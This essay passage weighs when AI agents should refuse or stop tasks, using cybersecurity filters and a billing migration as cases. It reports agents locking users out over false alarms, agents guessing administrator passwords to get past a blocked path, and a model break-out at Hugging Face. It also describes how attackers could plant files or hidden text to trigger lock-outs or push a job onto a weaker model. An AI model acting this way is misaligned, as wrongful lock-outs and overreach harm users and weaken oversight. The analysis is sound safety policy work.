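Outsiders can also set off a destructive refusal on purpose. If an agent will lock out a user who seems to be doing something terrible, an attacker only has to plant a file or send an email that makes the user look guilty. Criminals can protect themselves by running their agents on isolated machines, so most of the harm would fall on honest users. False alarms would add to it. If there are ten for each harmful job, an agent that locks people out causes ten wrongful lock-outs where one that only declines would cause ten delays. In a hypothetical example from hadad, doctors at a hospital lose access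 to medical records in the middle of critical procedures because an agent mistook routine maintenance for an attack.

hadad still allows the company that provides the model to ban an account or, in severe cases, alert the authorities. That division seems right, because a provider can gather more evidence than an agent has in one session and can hear an appeal. The startup's case also suggests a simple precaution that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. An agent that has no permission to change other people's access can't lock anyone out.

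### The case for strict filters

simeon_c's remedy is to remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that cut off a session, and to keep separate filters for biological dangers. The post accepts that this would help unskilled attackers but expects law-abiding companies to gain more, because they would adopt defensive tools faster. hadad would keep the safeguards and change only what happens after they trigger, so that the system stops and tells the user. The choice between these depends largely on whether training a model to refuse firmly also makes it act against users. Until someone runs experiments like the ones simeon_c proposes, hadad's remedy is the safer one to try first, since it gives up much less protection.

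simeon_c also suggests that the large developers estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If it is above half, the post argues, removing the safeguards trained into the models would be an obvious step. But this share counts only the attacks that got through. Suppose 1,000 attackers try closed models, the safeguards stop 900 of them, and another 80 attackers use open models. Closed models then account for 100 of the 180 attacks, or 56%, although the safeguards may have prevented 900 more. A developer would need to know what happened to the people it turned away.

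The attack on Hugging Face, which led to the best-known example of a harmful refusal, is also some evidence for filters. According to Antipov, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Filters might not have prevented the break-out, however.

Models also don't refuse reliably by themselves. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* describes a test of eight leading models on attacks against websites, in which six never refused to look for vulnerabilities in real systems. Some of that work would be legitimate with the owner's permission, but a model that never refuses can't be taking permission into account.

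Very rare misuse can justify a strict rule if the harm is large enough. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people, and should help with other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result. Refusing at one-in-a-million odds turns away 999,999 harmless people to stop one. That is reasonable if the one could cause mass deaths and the rest only lose an answer, but not if the worst outcome is a stolen password.

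### When users turn to another tool

Refusing a job often just moves it to another system. Cisco Talos reports that state-backed attackers who lost access to leading commercial models moved to open-weight models they could run themselves. Refusing still helps if those models are less capable, but Talos believes they have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

Honest users also switch to other models. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the US government in June 2026 to reverse a ban on Claude Fable 5. They argued that the ban took a tool away from defenders while GLM-5.2 took its place. A government ban differs from a model's refusal, but both leave defenders to choose between doing without and using something else. hadad expects that if the most careful developers' models cause outages, businesses will switch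 to other developers, even ones with weaker models.

The harm from such a move won't appear in the careful developer's records. Suppose a careful agent could do the billing migration with checks that remove 95% of the risk, leaving an expected loss of 50. It refuses, and the company hires a less careful agent whose checks remove 80%, leaving an expected loss of about 200. The refusal leaves the company about 150 worse off on average, while the careful agent's accident record stays clean.

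A careful agent doesn't have to accept a job just because someone else would take it. If its checks might catch nothing, it may be no safer than its rival. An agent that declines can still reduce the harm by telling the company what worried it, so that whoever takes over at least tests the backups first.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution comes closest to a rule about whole environments. It advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, as a surgeon would with an operation. This fits the billing job well, but it doesn't settle how much doubt should make Claude decline. It also doesn't help much when the reason for doubt appears only at call 120, because Claude then has to weigh the danger of finishing against the danger of stopping.

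Under the constitution, Claude also has options short of full refusal. It can help with part of a task or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. It shouldn't quietly deliver worse work, or change the task without the user's agreement. If Claude objects to an instruction, it can say so, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline, but it must not use deception or sabotage. A lock-out like the one at the startup would therefore be very hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rules.

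OpenAI concentrates more on how a model should work inside an environment. Under its guidance on side effects, summarised in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, avoid unpleasant surprises and prefer reversible steps. The model has to balance these aims against finishing the job quickly and well. For the billing agent, the guidance would favour copying the records over moving them, and keeping the old database until someone has checked the copy.

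The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also says that a model that can't carry out one instruction should make that clear and attempt the rest, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. Partial help like this works when the remaining part is useful by itself. The billing agent could refuse to change any records and still deliver a migration plan and a list of unexplained codes. Moving half the customers would also be partial help, but it might leave the company worse off than no help at all.

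OpenAI says its models should default to inaction when two of their most basic rules conflict. Such conflicts should be rare, because these rules mostly prohibit actions, such as contributing to a catastrophe or breaking the law. Inaction is a sensible default for a chatbot or an agent that hasn't started, but much less obviously so for an agent partway through a live migration.

Microsoft puts the most weight on staying within the rules. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around a rule. An agent that followed the draft wouldn't guess administrator passwords to get past a blocked path, which some agents did in the software-repair tests. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and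 it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

A failed task does little harm if the agent fails before changing anything. If the agent obeys Microsoft's rule by stopping at call 120, it might still leave the company with two incomplete sets of records. The rule would work better with Anthropic's advice to object early, and with a plan for backing out that the company has approved and the agent is allowed to carry out.

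Suppose the billing company's backups have never passed a test. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should raise this before it starts. OpenAI's guidance points towards reversible steps and a limited scope of autonomy that the company agrees to in advance. Microsoft's draft matters most if the agent later finds that it can finish only by exceeding its permissions. A company could reasonably want all of this from one agent, but it would still have to decide for itself whether the state of the backups is a reason to call off the job.

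Models often lack the facts they need to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the interaction. A billing agent may refuse a safe job because it doesn't know about a second backup. The company using the agent can prevent some such refusals by describing its safeguards in the request, if the agent can check that they exist.

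Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and that it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It adds that the Model Spec describes only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. These other parts can interrupt a long job even when the model behaves as intended. Claude might follow Anthropic's advice, raise no objection because it has none, and then lose its session at call 120 because a customer's name triggered a separate filter. Developers who want their models to raise objections before a job starts should design their filters to do the same where they can.

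### Passing the job to another model

Developers can give some users a less restricted model instead of applying the same filter to everyone. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

Vetting changes the share of jobs that are harmful. Suppose it reduces that share in cybersecurity from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A filter that still blocked 10% of the good jobs would turn away about 1,000 of them for each harmful one it caught, compared with about ten before. With the damage figures used earlier, the filter would be worth using on the public but not on the vetted group. However, a company that discovers an intruder at night can't wait for approval, so it has to apply before it needs the model.

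Bianco's post describes several ways an organisation can set its own limits on the model it uses. The organisation can run a model on its own hardware, though buying the chips may take months, or rent machines from a provider that adds no filters. Bianco also suggests that an industry could share one unrestricted model. If the whole industry were attacked, every member would need the model at once, much as Waymo's cars all needed the same remote workers during the blackout.

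The post's hybrid option is to use a leading cloud model for most work and automatically send whatever it refuses to a smaller model that the organisation controls. This guarantees an answer without much new equipment, but the organisation has to maintain two systems, and the second model may interpret a request differently. Requests that the first model was right to refuse also get answered after a few seconds' delay, so the organisation needs to set some limits of its own on the second model.

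Switching models partway through a job is riskier than switching before it starts. If each of the billing agent's calls had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of migrations would pass to the weaker model at least once, usually with some records already moved. As hadad warns, an attacker could also force the switch by hiding text about hacking in a customer record. The weaker model would then read the rest of the attacker's instructions while holding credentials for the live system.

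A safer arrangement would send the whole job to the second model before work starts, or limit that model to reading until a person has approved the change. This would suit Hugging Face's investigation well, because analysts can study copies of the logs and check the model's conclusions against the originals. It would suit the billing migration only until the first command that changes a record.
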